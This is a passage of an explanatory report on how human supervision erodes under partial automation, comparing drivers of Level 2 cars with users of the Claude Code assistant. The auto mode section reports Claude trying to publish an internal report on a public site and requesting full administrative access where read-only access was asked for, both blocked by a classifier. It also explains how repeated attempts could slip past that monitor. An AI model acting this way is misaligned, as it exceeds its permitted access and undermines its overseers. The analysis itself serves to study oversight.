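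Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give assistants more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work, and 59% asked for limits on what the assistant can access or change, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo damage. Limits and an undo function would protect people who knowingly skip prompts as well as those who misunderstand them. A clearer view helps only if somebody looks at it, and just 20% of the respondents kept or checked a log of what their assistants did.

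## What happened when safeguards were added or changed

When users stop supervising a product, its maker can try to keep their attention or stop relying on it. Carmakers have mostly tried to keep drivers attentive with sensors, alerts and lockouts. Anthropic has instead moved towards having software review its coding assistant's actions in place of the user. Each change tests whether design can keep people in the role that the product's intended level of automation assumes, but most of these tests are weak because the makers changed several things at once or left no comparison group.

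### Steering-wheel sensors and cameras

The torque sensors in the crashed Teslas might not register a light touch on the wheel, and the same problem showed up in ordinary driving. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) recorded 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through steering torque, although the car had a camera facing the driver. In about half of the mildest alerts, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

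A camera measures a driver's attention more directly than a steering-wheel torque sensor does. In 2020 the NTSB again asked six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better method, and it has since rated five of their responses acceptable and one unacceptable. It considers Ford's combination of camera and torque sensor an improvement, even though the BlueCruise crashes showed that a brief look at the road could reset the system's timer and that the camera could not identify a phone held in front of the driver.

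These cases show how each sensor fails, but not how much a camera improves drivers' behavior. Measuring that would require testing the same car with each sensor, but carmakers have usually changed the alerts and the steering along with the sensor.

### Learning the timing of an alert

Attention reminders usually escalate, starting gently to avoid annoying or startling the driver. In the cars that Mueller and colleagues studied, Autopilot's reminders had four stages.

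| Stage | What the driver saw | What the driver heard | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon, written instruction, flashing blue light | Nothing | Carried on |
| 2 | Red icon, faster flashing | One tone | Carried on |
| 3 | Red icon, faster flashing | Two tones | Carried on |
| 4 | Large red icon, notice that automatic steering was unavailable | Continuous tone | Slowed down and locked the driver out for the rest of the trip |

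The silent first stage of an alert could last about 15 seconds. The drivers received 3,858 alerts over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, about one every three miles, and 98% of them ended at the first stage. The pattern changed over the month.

| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

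In the first week, 38 of 831 alerts (4.6%) went beyond the first stage, compared with 9 of 1,113 (0.8%) in the fourth week. Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned the timing of the alerts and used the gaps between them to do other things.

The data on hands support this more strongly than the overall alert rate does. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week, but only 43% in the fourth. If those shares also hold for the alerts that analysts couldn't code, the rate of alerts with both hands off the wheel went from

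0.20 × 262 = 52 to 0.57 × 331 = 189

per 1,000 miles. It more than tripled, while alerts to drivers who were touching the wheel fell by about a third. The 26% rise in first-stage alerts combines these two opposite trends.

Around the time of these alerts, drivers also spent more time on activities unrelated to driving and more time looking down or over their shoulder. Each share of time rose by nine percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. After an alert ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than they had in the first week.

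The evidence that drivers responded faster is weaker. First-stage alerts shortened by about half a second after the first week but did not shorten further. In both the first week and the last, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back. They seem to have become better at responding before the alert escalated, without reacting any faster.

The alerts also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road and mirrors 77% of the time just before a first-stage alert, 56% during it, and 74% afterwards. The figure fell during the alert because Autopilot displayed its message on the central screen. A written instruction there is a poor way to get drivers to look ahead, particularly when the system is monitoring their hands.

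Nobody in the study drove without reminders, so these results don't show that the drivers would have been safer without them. Analysts coded only the ten seconds on either side of each alert, so the results can't show how attention changed over whole trips. The drivers were also getting used to both an unfamiliar car and Autopilot. Even so, it is hard to explain why escalations fell while hands-off driving rose unless drivers were adapting to the alerts. Stronger reminders did not clearly solve the problem in the Volvo trials either, where the group with the updated warnings was distracted throughout the month.

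### Lockouts

Lockouts stop a driver from misusing the system for the rest of the trip, but the driver who must then steer may have been ignoring the alerts. It is less clear whether lockouts improve behaviour on later trips.

Four of the 14 Tesla drivers had a total of 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. The number fell from nine in the first week to four, two and then one. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that lockouts deter serious misuse, but most of the decline comes from one driver, who may just have learned when to touch the wheel. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases within two seconds. They may have missed the lockout notice or not understood it.

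Some lockouts may also have penalised the wrong behaviour. Analysts could see the driver's hands in nine of the cases, and in eight of those the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the first alert began. Drivers learn little about supervision from a lockout if they think they were already complying.

In IIHS's 2022 survey of regular users, around 40% of those with Autopilot or Super Cruise reported that the system had switched off and would not restart, though some had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout. Autopilot and Super Cruise users were also far more comfortable treating their cars as self-driving than users of Nissan's system, which had no lockout. The three systems differ in many other ways, but the possibility of a lockout evidently did not convince these Autopilot and Super Cruise users that they had to supervise the car.

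### The IIHS ratings

In March 2024 IIHS began rating partial automation safeguards. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), it rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable (Teammate on the Lexus LS), two marginal (those on the GMC Sierra and Nissan Ariya) and 11 poor.

| Area | What IIHS required | Systems that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|
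| Driver monitoring | Notice when the driver looks down, has hands off the wheel or occupied, or is hidden from the camera | None |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown before 20 seconds | 4 |
| Emergency procedure | Slow the car within 35 seconds, call for help and prevent a restart during that drive | 1 |
| Safety features | Work only with seat belts fastened and emergency braking and lane departure prevention on | 3 |

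IIHS also rated how far each system keeps the driver involved in decisions such as changing lanes. At least one system did well in each area, so IIHS argued that carmakers already had the solutions, some of which would need only a software update.

A good result for reminders doesn't guarantee that the driver will see a hazard in time. Ford's systems met every requirement for reminders, although the Mustang Mach-E was rated poor overall. IIHS allows ten seconds before a two-part alert. At 75 mph, a car covers about 335 metres in that time, which is most of the distance of about 400 metres from which the stopped Honda in San Antonio was visible. IIHS's test driver also looked away continuously, whereas the San Antonio driver kept glancing back at the road.

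IIHS appears not to have published a second round of these ratings. The Tesla results are especially dated, because IIHS tested software from before the December 2023 recall. Carmakers also have little to gain from improving their safeguards, since a car can earn Top Safety Pick+, IIHS's best-known award, whatever its safeguard rating. The Tesla Model Y won the award in September 2026. *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists criteria for crash tests, headlights and crash prevention, but none for partial-automation safeguards.

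### The recall of two million Teslas

On 12 December 2023, Tesla told NHTSA that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It recalled 2,031,220 cars and sent them a wireless update that changed the safeguards.

Tesla's update added alerts and checks for drivers using Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Teslarati quotes Tesla as saying that these included extra checks when drivers used Autosteer off controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would eventually lose access to the feature. The update made it harder to keep using Autosteer on unsuitable roads but did not block it there.

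In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's recall remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that had received the remedy and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. The agency also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had since sent out further updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had not included them in the recall.

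In one test, NHTSA compared cars with and without Tesla's Autopilot recall update when the cabin camera could not see the driver. It could not find a difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This is a serious shortcoming in a remedy for misuse, but the test doesn't show whether the update made a difference for drivers the camera could see.

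Twenty crashes in about four months are not enough to show that the remedy failed. Even a very effective remedy would not have prevented every crash, and nobody can tell whether the crash rate rose or fell without knowing how far the updated cars drove on Autopilot.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, as remedied by the end of 2025, so slow installation is not the problem. But a car counts as remedied once it has the software, even if its owner never turned on the optional part.

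The inquiry still appears to be open more than two and a half years after it began. NHTSA has meanwhile opened or expanded two investigations of Full Self-Driving, but Claims Journal reports that these concern traffic violations and the system's performance in poor visibility, which mainly involve what the car does.

Tesla could probably answer the question by comparing alerts, takeovers and crashes per Autopilot mile before and after each car received the update. About 90% of the cars had it by the end of March 2024, and most of the rest received it later. Owners who install updates late may differ from others, but comparing each car with itself would remove much of that difference.

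### Tesla's attention rules in 2025 and 2026

Tesla has since loosened some of its monitoring. In November 2025 Elon Musk told shareholders that, after looking at safety statistics, the company would let drivers text while using Full Self-Driving within a month or two, according to TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows*. When an owner asked on 4 December whether version 14.2.1 already allowed long periods of phone use, Musk answered that it did, "depending on context of surrounding traffic", according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025).

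Electrek suspected that Tesla had relaxed driver monitoring in situations such as stop-and-go traffic and red lights, and pointed out that the driver still carried the risk. Tesla did not change the driver's official duties. Full Self-Driving remained a Level 2 system, and Fortune (2025) noted that the Model Y manual still told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features. Texting while driving was also illegal in every state except Montana.

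Looking at a phone in a stationary queue is less dangerous than at 75 mph, so a system could reasonably vary its alerts with traffic. But the Autopilot study suggests that drivers use alerts to learn what they can do. A driver who gets no alert while texting in a queue may conclude that texting is allowed, then try it at higher speed.

A June 2026 update, version 14.3.3, is harder to classify as tighter or looser. Basenor's *Tesla Admits Driver Monitoring Change Was Never Documented*, a post on a vendor's blog, reports that the update made gaze tracking more sensitive, and more accurate in low light and with glasses, to reduce unnecessary prompts. A better sensor can catch more real lapses and still produce fewer false alarms, which would help because many alerts went to drivers already touching the wheel. But prompts would also become less frequent if Tesla tolerated longer looks away, so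 we can't tell from their number alone whether drivers are paying more attention.

Basenor also reports that Tesla has changed its monitoring software without mentioning it in the release notes. If so, researchers may attribute a change in drivers' behaviour to experience when the software change caused it. Some owners deliberately defeat the monitoring, which leaves the system with no reliable evidence of whether they are paying attention.

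### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026, according to the NTSB. The systems must monitor the driver's gaze and warn of distraction during both manual driving and partial automation. Euro NCAP's stricter thresholds are required only for its top ratings, not by law. It is too early to measure an effect on crashes, because the rules have covered all new vehicles for only a few months and most cars on the road are older.

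The United States has no equivalent standard. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop one with SAE International and then require new Level 2 cars to meet it. In 2022 NHTSA included driver monitoring in a five- and ten-year plan for its safety ratings, and the NTSB replied that the technology was far from new. By July 2025 NHTSA had told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest, but that NHTSA could write a standard without SAE's help. NHTSA presented some early research that November.

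After the BlueCruise investigation, the NTSB (2026) sent new recommendations on 14 April. It asked NHTSA to require monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 that would:

- warn drivers about short glances that add up over time
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it
- issue alerts through more than one sense, soon enough to limit the time spent looking away.

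It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles, to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to tighten the system's speed tolerances. It asked for replies to its letters within 90 days, by mid-July, but the recommendations are not binding. They also concern new vehicles, so adopting them would not by itself change cars like the two in the crashes.

The NTSB doesn't expect monitoring to be enough. It argues that directives and warnings have limited effect and that carmakers should design systems that keep the driver involved, for example by letting the driver and the car share the steering. In an IIHS survey, owners whose cars allowed this were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. These are owners' predictions of their own behavior, and people who buy different cars may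 differ in caution. BlueCruise already allowed shared steering, yet the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel. The NTSB acknowledges that the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

### Replacing the user's check in Claude Code

Anthropic instead addressed approval fatigue by reducing the number of approvals. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks whether actions are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

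When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, manual approval returns. Users cannot approve some actions within auto mode, such as sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. They have to leave the mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which an upload of a report to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. In another case, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked it because it went far beyond the request.

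The limit on repeated blocks matters because an assistant can try again. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. If it had the same chance of stopping each of three separate dangerous attempts, at least one would get through with probability

1 − 0.89³ = 30%.

Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that catches one bad action will probably catch similar ones. Many blocked actions also may not be dangerous. The calculation still shows why a high success rate on single commands is not enough when the assistant can keep trying.

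Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In late October the company began extending it to most Claude apps on those plans. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it, though some were asked whether to switch. Auto mode was still optional for Enterprise customers in August.

The new default's effect on supervision depends on how a person worked before. If they read every prompt, a machine now checks most actions instead. Someone who approved prompts by reflex loses little, and someone who switches from bypass mode gains a check. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

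*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This figure reflects how often people have to respond, but doesn't measure how often they look at the work. The article also describes users who still review some work themselves. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' code. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure.

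These people focus on the actions where mistakes would do the most harm, as Anthropic recommends. But they are customers Anthropic chose to feature, so their habits may not be typical. The same article quotes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who was pleased that employees no longer had to monitor their agents for hours.

### Flagged sessions with serious harm

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

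Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The percentages refer to flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm. The safety systems might, to use an invented figure, flag three times as many sessions in auto mode as in the other mode.

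| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

If the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as sessions in the other mode (6.3 ÷ 2.4), auto mode would have a higher overall rate of harmful sessions, even with a much lower share among those flagged. That is possible, because people may give auto mode longer tasks with more actions that could trigger a flag. The systems might just as well flag auto mode sessions less often, and then the published figures would understate its advantage.

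Users also chose their mode at the time, so people with more dangerous work may have preferred manual approval, which would make it look worse than it is. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the controlled experiment is better evidence because people and the classifier were given the same commands.

The August switch offers a better test on real work. Anthropic made the new mode the default on some plans and left it optional on others, so it could compare how the rate of serious harm across all sessions changed in each group. It would have to count everyone on the affected plans, including those who switched back, so that the comparison isn't limited to people who liked the new mode.

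### Holding attention or depending on it less

Driver monitoring works best against long lapses. A car can detect that someone has looked down for ten seconds, sound an alarm and eventually slow down. Monitoring works less well against drivers who learn what the sensor accepts, and no sensor can detect whether a person looking at the road expects the car to brake. Better sensors and shorter timers can reduce these gaps, but more alerts may annoy attentive drivers.

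Automatic review avoids the boredom that affects human reviewers, but a classifier can misinterpret a command in the same way as the assistant. Repeated blocks also bring back the problem Bainbridge described, because they return the decision to a user who may have been away for hours and must now judge an unusual situation. Yan's participants were no better at refusing doubtful actions when they had fewer prompts to answer.

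Cars already have safeguards that depend less on the driver's attention. Automatic emergency braking acts even if the driver hasn't noticed the hazard, and a system that works only on mapped motorways doesn't rely on the driver to choose a suitable road. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that front crash prevention halves front-to-rear collisions. But emergency braking was on and did not activate in either BlueCruise crash, so neither driver could safely rely on it.

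Claude Code can hold a blocked command until somebody answers, which usually just causes a delay, but a car at motorway speed cannot pause while its driver works out what is happening. To stop depending on the driver's attention, the car would have to detect the hazards that Level 2 systems miss, then either give the driver time to take over or stop safely on its own. Until cars can do this, they have to monitor their drivers, even though drivers adapt to the monitoring.

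## Whether the levels describe stable categories

Drivers in the month-long Autopilot study behaved differently in the fourth week than in the first, and Tesla has since changed its monitoring through software updates. The cars remained Level 2 despite both changes. Whether that is a flaw depends on what a level is supposed to describe, which could be the maker's intention, the driver's behavior, or both.

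### Levels as statements of design intent

SAE International bases a feature's level on what the manufacturer intended, regardless of what the driver or the car does on a given trip. It says levels are "assigned, rather than measured" because no set of tests could conclusively establish them. Even many miles without a problem would not be enough, because the levels differ in what the manufacturer designed the car to do when something goes wrong, and an observer may never see that happen. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, which sets out a method for sorting features into levels, also concludes that classifying a feature correctly requires the manufacturer's own description of proper use.

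Under SAE's rule, a Level 5 car remains Level 5 even if it encounters one road it cannot handle, and a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

The best argument for this rule is that it keeps drivers responsible. If the level depended on behaviour, a driver who stopped watching a Level 2 car would change its level and no longer have a duty to watch it. Similarly, a speed limit still applies on a road where most drivers exceed it. On this view, people who misuse the car perform their role badly, but its level is still correct.

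SAE applies its levels to whichever feature is engaged, not to the whole car. This is its answer to the complaint that a fixed level cannot describe a changing trip. One car might offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, Level 3 driving in traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and its driver could use all four in a day.

This defence makes the levels stable, but if no observation of drivers can count against a level, the level can't be used to predict what drivers will do. SAE accepts much of this. It calls the levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative" and says that nobody should infer from a level that a feature is safe or unsafe. But it also wants the document to clarify the driver's role and to be useful in the media and public discourse. Evidence about users is relevant to whether the document achieves those aims, because they depend on what people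 outside engineering understand.

### The case that the levels mislead

In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), Philip Koopman argues that a car that meets only SAE's minimum requirements for its level is unlikely to be safe. He points out that Level 2 requires continuous vigilance from the driver, which people are bad at, while SAE treats driver monitoring as useful but optional.

Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* uses stop signs to illustrate the problem. A driver whose car stops at only half of them will be ready to brake at every one, but if the car has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it drives through the thousandth.

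The example shows that the assumed role can disappear as a system improves, but it doesn't show that the better car is more dangerous. Over 1,000 stop signs, the first car fails 500 times and the second fails once. If drivers catch 99.9% of the first car's failures and 50% of the second's, the expected number that nobody catches is the same:

500 × 0.001 = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

If drivers caught more than half of the second car's failures, that car would be safer, even with much less attentive drivers. A maker could therefore defend a Level 2 system on its overall safety record, but not by claiming that drivers supervise it as the level assumes.

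Level 3 users are free to look away from the road but are still expected to notice an evident mechanical failure. Koopman doubts that they will. He has seen people drive on with a flat tyre or with smoke pouring from the car, apparently unaware of it, and someone absorbed in a film is even less likely to notice. A driver who does feel a wheel come off in fast, dense traffic probably won't work out what is happening before the car hits something.

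Koopman also objects to the short warning before a takeover. SAE requires a Level 3 system to give the user sufficient time to respond but does not say how long that is. When Koopman wrote, the international standard for automated lane keeping allowed ten seconds and covered only slow traffic jams. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 333 metres at 120 km/h. A system that gave too little time would not meet SAE's definition, so Koopman's criticism is more about how hard the definition is to meet at high speed than about the definition itself.

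Koopman considers several ways to make Level 3 safe. The maker could monitor the user's attention, although the user has even less to do than at Level 2. It could limit the feature to roads where stopping in the lane is acceptably safe and make the car stop after any relevant failure, whether or not the user responds. Or it could guarantee that the car always reaches a safe state by itself, but then the car would be Level 4 by definition. On this account, Level 3 is still possible, mainly for slow traffic, but much of what would make it safe also makes it less like Level 3. The written boundary between Levels 3 and 4 also needed clarifying, which was the main change in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

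Drivers may not know which level they are using. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, review research suggesting that consumers clearly understand only Levels 0 and 5. They cite one survey in which 92% of consumers in Europe thought that self-driving cars were already on sale, although no maker had yet launched even a Level 3 car there. The owner's manuals they examined for several Level 2 systems, including BlueCruise, Autopilot and Super Cruise, use the manufacturers' own product names instead of the levels.

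The numbering adds to the confusion because people read 0 to 5 as a progression, despite SAE's objections. Some suppliers advertise "Level 2+", although SAE rules out fractional or qualified levels. According to an essay published by Technology and Society, a scheme makes a poor roadmap if it points in one direction without indicating whether the destination is desirable.

Specialists can disagree about the lower levels as well. Kim and colleagues place lane keeping assistance in Level 1, whereas SAE excludes it from the levels because it intervenes only momentarily. The disagreement may be about the name, since Kim and colleagues describe a system that keeps the car centred, but a shared vocabulary is supposed to prevent disagreements over names.

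Critics have proposed simpler schemes. Koopman (2021) argues in *A Driver-Centric User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* for categories based on the driver's responsibilities instead of the engineer's view of the technology. Koopman (2021) adds in *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* that a consumer should be able to understand the scheme from a single picture. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes a scheme from Zenseact, a driving software company, that divides functions into supervised and unsupervised. Kim and colleagues suggest four public categories (manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation), backed by a more detailed classification for experts that separates what the system can do from what the person must do.

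None of these has clearly proved better. Kim and colleagues cite research that tested alternative names and found no best term for Levels 2, 3 or 4. Their own evidence comes from a three-hour workshop with seven experts, so it can't show how ordinary drivers would respond. A clearer label would help an owner who thinks the car needs no supervision, but not one like the San Antonio driver, who stopped watching even though he understood the system's limitations.

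### A joint property of design, user and enforcement

If neither the design nor the label determines what the driver does, one could instead treat the level as depending on how the maker built the system, how a particular person uses it, and what the car does when that person stops supervising.

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues note in *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2025) that cars at the same SAE level can differ in design, for example in whether lane centring stays on while the driver steers. One Level 2 system may also refuse to run outside its operational design domain, while another leaves the driver to judge whether it is within that domain. Koopman argues that the car should enforce these limits itself, because a driver can't be expected to know when lane markings have become too faded for a camera or when haze has become fog.

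Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, come closest to putting this view into mathematics. They call SAE's static levels inadequate for real-time driving and propose that the car should adjust its automation continuously to the driver and the surroundings. They give the vehicle an engagement index, *V*, from 0 (no automation available) to 1 (full automation), and the driver an involvement index, *D*, from 0 (unable to contribute) to 1 (able to do the whole task). Each has a deficit, which is 1 minus the index. For a road of a given complexity, the cumulative deficit is

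(1 − *V*) + (1 − *D*) − 1 = 1 − (*V* + *D*).

If the deficit is positive, the driver and the car together lack the resources to drive safely. A Level 2 car with *V* = 0.7 and a fairly attentive driver with *D* = 0.6 have a deficit of −0.3, which leaves some margin. If the driver becomes engrossed in a phone and *D* falls to 0.2, the deficit rises to +0.1 and the combination is unsafe, although the SAE level is the same.

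Halin and colleagues acknowledge that the sum assumes perfect cooperation, with each partner covering what the other lacks. That assumption failed in San Antonio. Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Someone might still have scored the car at 0.9 for a straight, nearly empty motorway and its driver at 0.3 for his brief glances. The formula would then give a comfortable margin of 0.2, although both missed the stationary vehicle. Nobody can yet measure either index reliably, and Halin and colleagues present the framework as a research programme.

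A level defined this way describes real driving better than SAE's does, but it can change from one minute to the next, so a dealer can't print it on a window sticker and a legislator can't easily write it into a statute. It is useful for studying and controlling supervision, but the designed level is still useful for telling people their duties in advance. It is unclear how far the two can differ before the designed level stops being informative.

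### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Researchers have proposed similar levels for AI agents, and early attempts to use them have had similar problems. Feng and colleagues defined five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The roles range from directing the work to mostly watching it.

Wu and colleagues based the first version of their 2026 developer survey on these roles. They tested it on three people, who thought aloud as they answered. The participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so Wu and colleagues replaced the options with a five-point scale from close human supervision to independent work by the agent.

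Three people are too few to justify rejecting the framework, and they were choosing survey answers, not controlling an agent. Still, the roles could confuse a programmer. Someone who answers every permission prompt in Claude Code's Manual mode, its strictest everyday setting, might pick "approver", the role that gives the agent the second most autonomy of the five. The same person may plan a change with the assistant, answer its questions, approve a command and watch it run tests, all within an hour.

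On the simpler scale, two developers may both choose the midpoint even though one approves each command and the other reads the finished code. The scale measures how much independence they think they allow, but not which checks they make. Designers of driving automation levels also have to choose between categories that specify the person's job and categories that people can understand quickly.

Answers on the simpler scale also suggest that no single level fits either a type of work or a person. For testing, 53% of developers gave their agents high autonomy and 12% kept them under close supervision. For planning, 34% gave high autonomy, including 13% who let the agent work independently. Developers' overall habits explained more of the variation than the type of work did, but the two together left about 70% unexplained. The rest may come from developers treating particular activities differently,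 influences that Wu and colleagues did not measure, or imprecise answers. How much freedom a developer usually gives an agent is therefore only a rough guide to how closely they will supervise it on a given task.

### A test of stability

A level could be useful without describing every user perfectly. It would be reasonable to call it a stable category of use, and not only of design, if it met three conditions:

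- Users can tell which level they are in.
- Their behaviour differs between levels in the way the maker assumes.
- The difference survives software updates and months of use.

To check the first condition, researchers could stop users at random and ask what they currently have to watch for. For the second, they would need to measure how the same people behave at different levels, such as where drivers look or how many dangerous commands programmers refuse. For the third, they would need to repeat the same measurements after an update and after several months.

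The table applies the test to three driving systems and one coding assistant. Tesla's entry is the supervised version of Full Self-Driving, which private owners were using in 2026. The Level 3 entry is Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. According to Halin and colleagues, it became the world's first fully certified Level 3 system in 2022, for use on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, and a 2025 update raised this to 95 km/h under certain conditions.

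| Product and mode | Can users tell? | Do they behave as assumed? | Does the difference last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise, hands-required | Probably, because the car asks for hands on the wheel | Unknown | Doubtful, since Volvo and Tesla drivers let go more within a month |
| BlueCruise, hands-free | Partly; the San Antonio driver knew the limitations | Not always, as two fatal crashes show | Unknown |
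| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Partly; the manual is clear but the publicity is mixed | Not always; some drivers sleep | Doubtful, since updates change the monitoring |
| Drive Pilot (Level 3) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Code, Manual | Partly; broad allow rules silence many prompts | Poorly in Anthropic's test | No; detection fell within a session |
| Claude Code, auto | Unknown; many users start there by default | Partly; some return to manual review for sensitive work | Unknown; the default dates from August 2026 |
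| Claude Code, bypass | Probably, because a dialog explains it on first use | Yes for the lack of prompts, unknown for isolation | The same |

None of the seven has been shown to pass, in many cases because nobody has published the necessary evidence. The most important missing evidence is how Drive Pilot's users behave over months. Without it, nobody can say whether the line between Levels 2 and 3 makes the intended difference on the road. In 2018 guidance quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026), NHTSA warned that a good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system "may appear to be the same" to an average driver.

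BlueCruise's two modes are both Level 2 and differ mainly in whether drivers may take their hands off the wheel. The modes would count as stable categories if drivers let go of the wheel in hands-free mode and watched the road equally well in both. The best evidence would come from comparing how the same owners use each mode on the same motorways.

Software updates to Full Self-Driving raise a problem for the third condition that has little to do with experience. Tesla can change when the car warns a driver without changing the product's name or level. An owner who learns what the car allows one month may be wrong about it the next. To test whether the role had persisted, researchers would need to know which software version each driver was using.

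The evidence against stable categories is clearest for manual mode. It is designed for a person to judge each action, yet Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands and caught fewer as sessions went on. Programmers protecting their own work may do better, but the decline within a session is hard to reconcile with the person having a stable role.

Bypass mode comes closest to being a stable category because users don't have to watch the assistant work, so there is no vigilance for habituation to weaken. The mode does rely on users having isolated the environment beforehand, and they could grow careless about that, particularly since the warning normally doesn't return after they accept it. But a program could check the isolation once, at the start, whereas a user who supervises the assistant has to stay vigilant for the whole task.

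This may also be why levels at the ends of a scale are easier to understand. A person who does everything or nothing has a role that is simple to describe and doesn't depend on catching rare errors. The middle levels require people to hold back most of the time and then act quickly, which is harder to explain and to do.

### Users who supervise more than they need to

Some users supervise more than the design requires, so a defender of the levels could object that this argument focuses too much on people who stop watching. Halin and colleagues note that some drivers never activate their cars' automation. In the researchers' simulator experiment, people used adaptive cruise control less on busy roads. Mukherjee and colleagues describe interviews with 26 professional safety drivers, who brake or steer in anticipation and take over early because they expect the automation to make mistakes.

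Even if some drivers supervise too much and others too little, so that a level might be right on average, one driver's extra care does not prevent a crash in someone else's car. Too much supervision wastes effort and may cancel the benefit of the automation, while too little can kill somebody. Careful drivers can also hide faults. If safety drivers routinely correct a car before it makes a visible mistake, its maker may conclude that the system is more reliable than it is and release it to less careful drivers.

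The stronger version of the objection is that users move their checks to another point. Salerno and colleagues cite research identifying four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits in advance, planning together, monitoring the work, and reviewing it afterwards. A level based on permission prompts would leave out most of this. A developer who approves commands without reading them, but runs the assistant in a sealed container and inspects every changed line, may be supervising well.

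In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% of developers restricted what the agent could access, and 50% required extra human review for high-risk changes. But across 110 pairings of a type of work with a safeguard, none showed a significant association between how much autonomy developers gave agents and whether they used the safeguard. If developers were moving their checks elsewhere, those who gave agents more autonomy should have used more of these safeguards.

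Careful habits seemed to go together. Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line comparisons of code before and after a change, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. The opposite would have been more likely if they had been relying on later review as a substitute for close review at approval. These are self-reports, and only six of the 76 pairings of a review practice with a type of action were significant, so the finding is suggestive. Some individual developers may still move their checks to a later stage, but there is no sign that developers as a group do.

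The test's second condition should therefore count any check, whenever it takes place, that can catch a mistake before it does harm. This helps coding assistants, whose mistakes can often be reversed, but does little for Level 2 cars.

### Who is legally the driver

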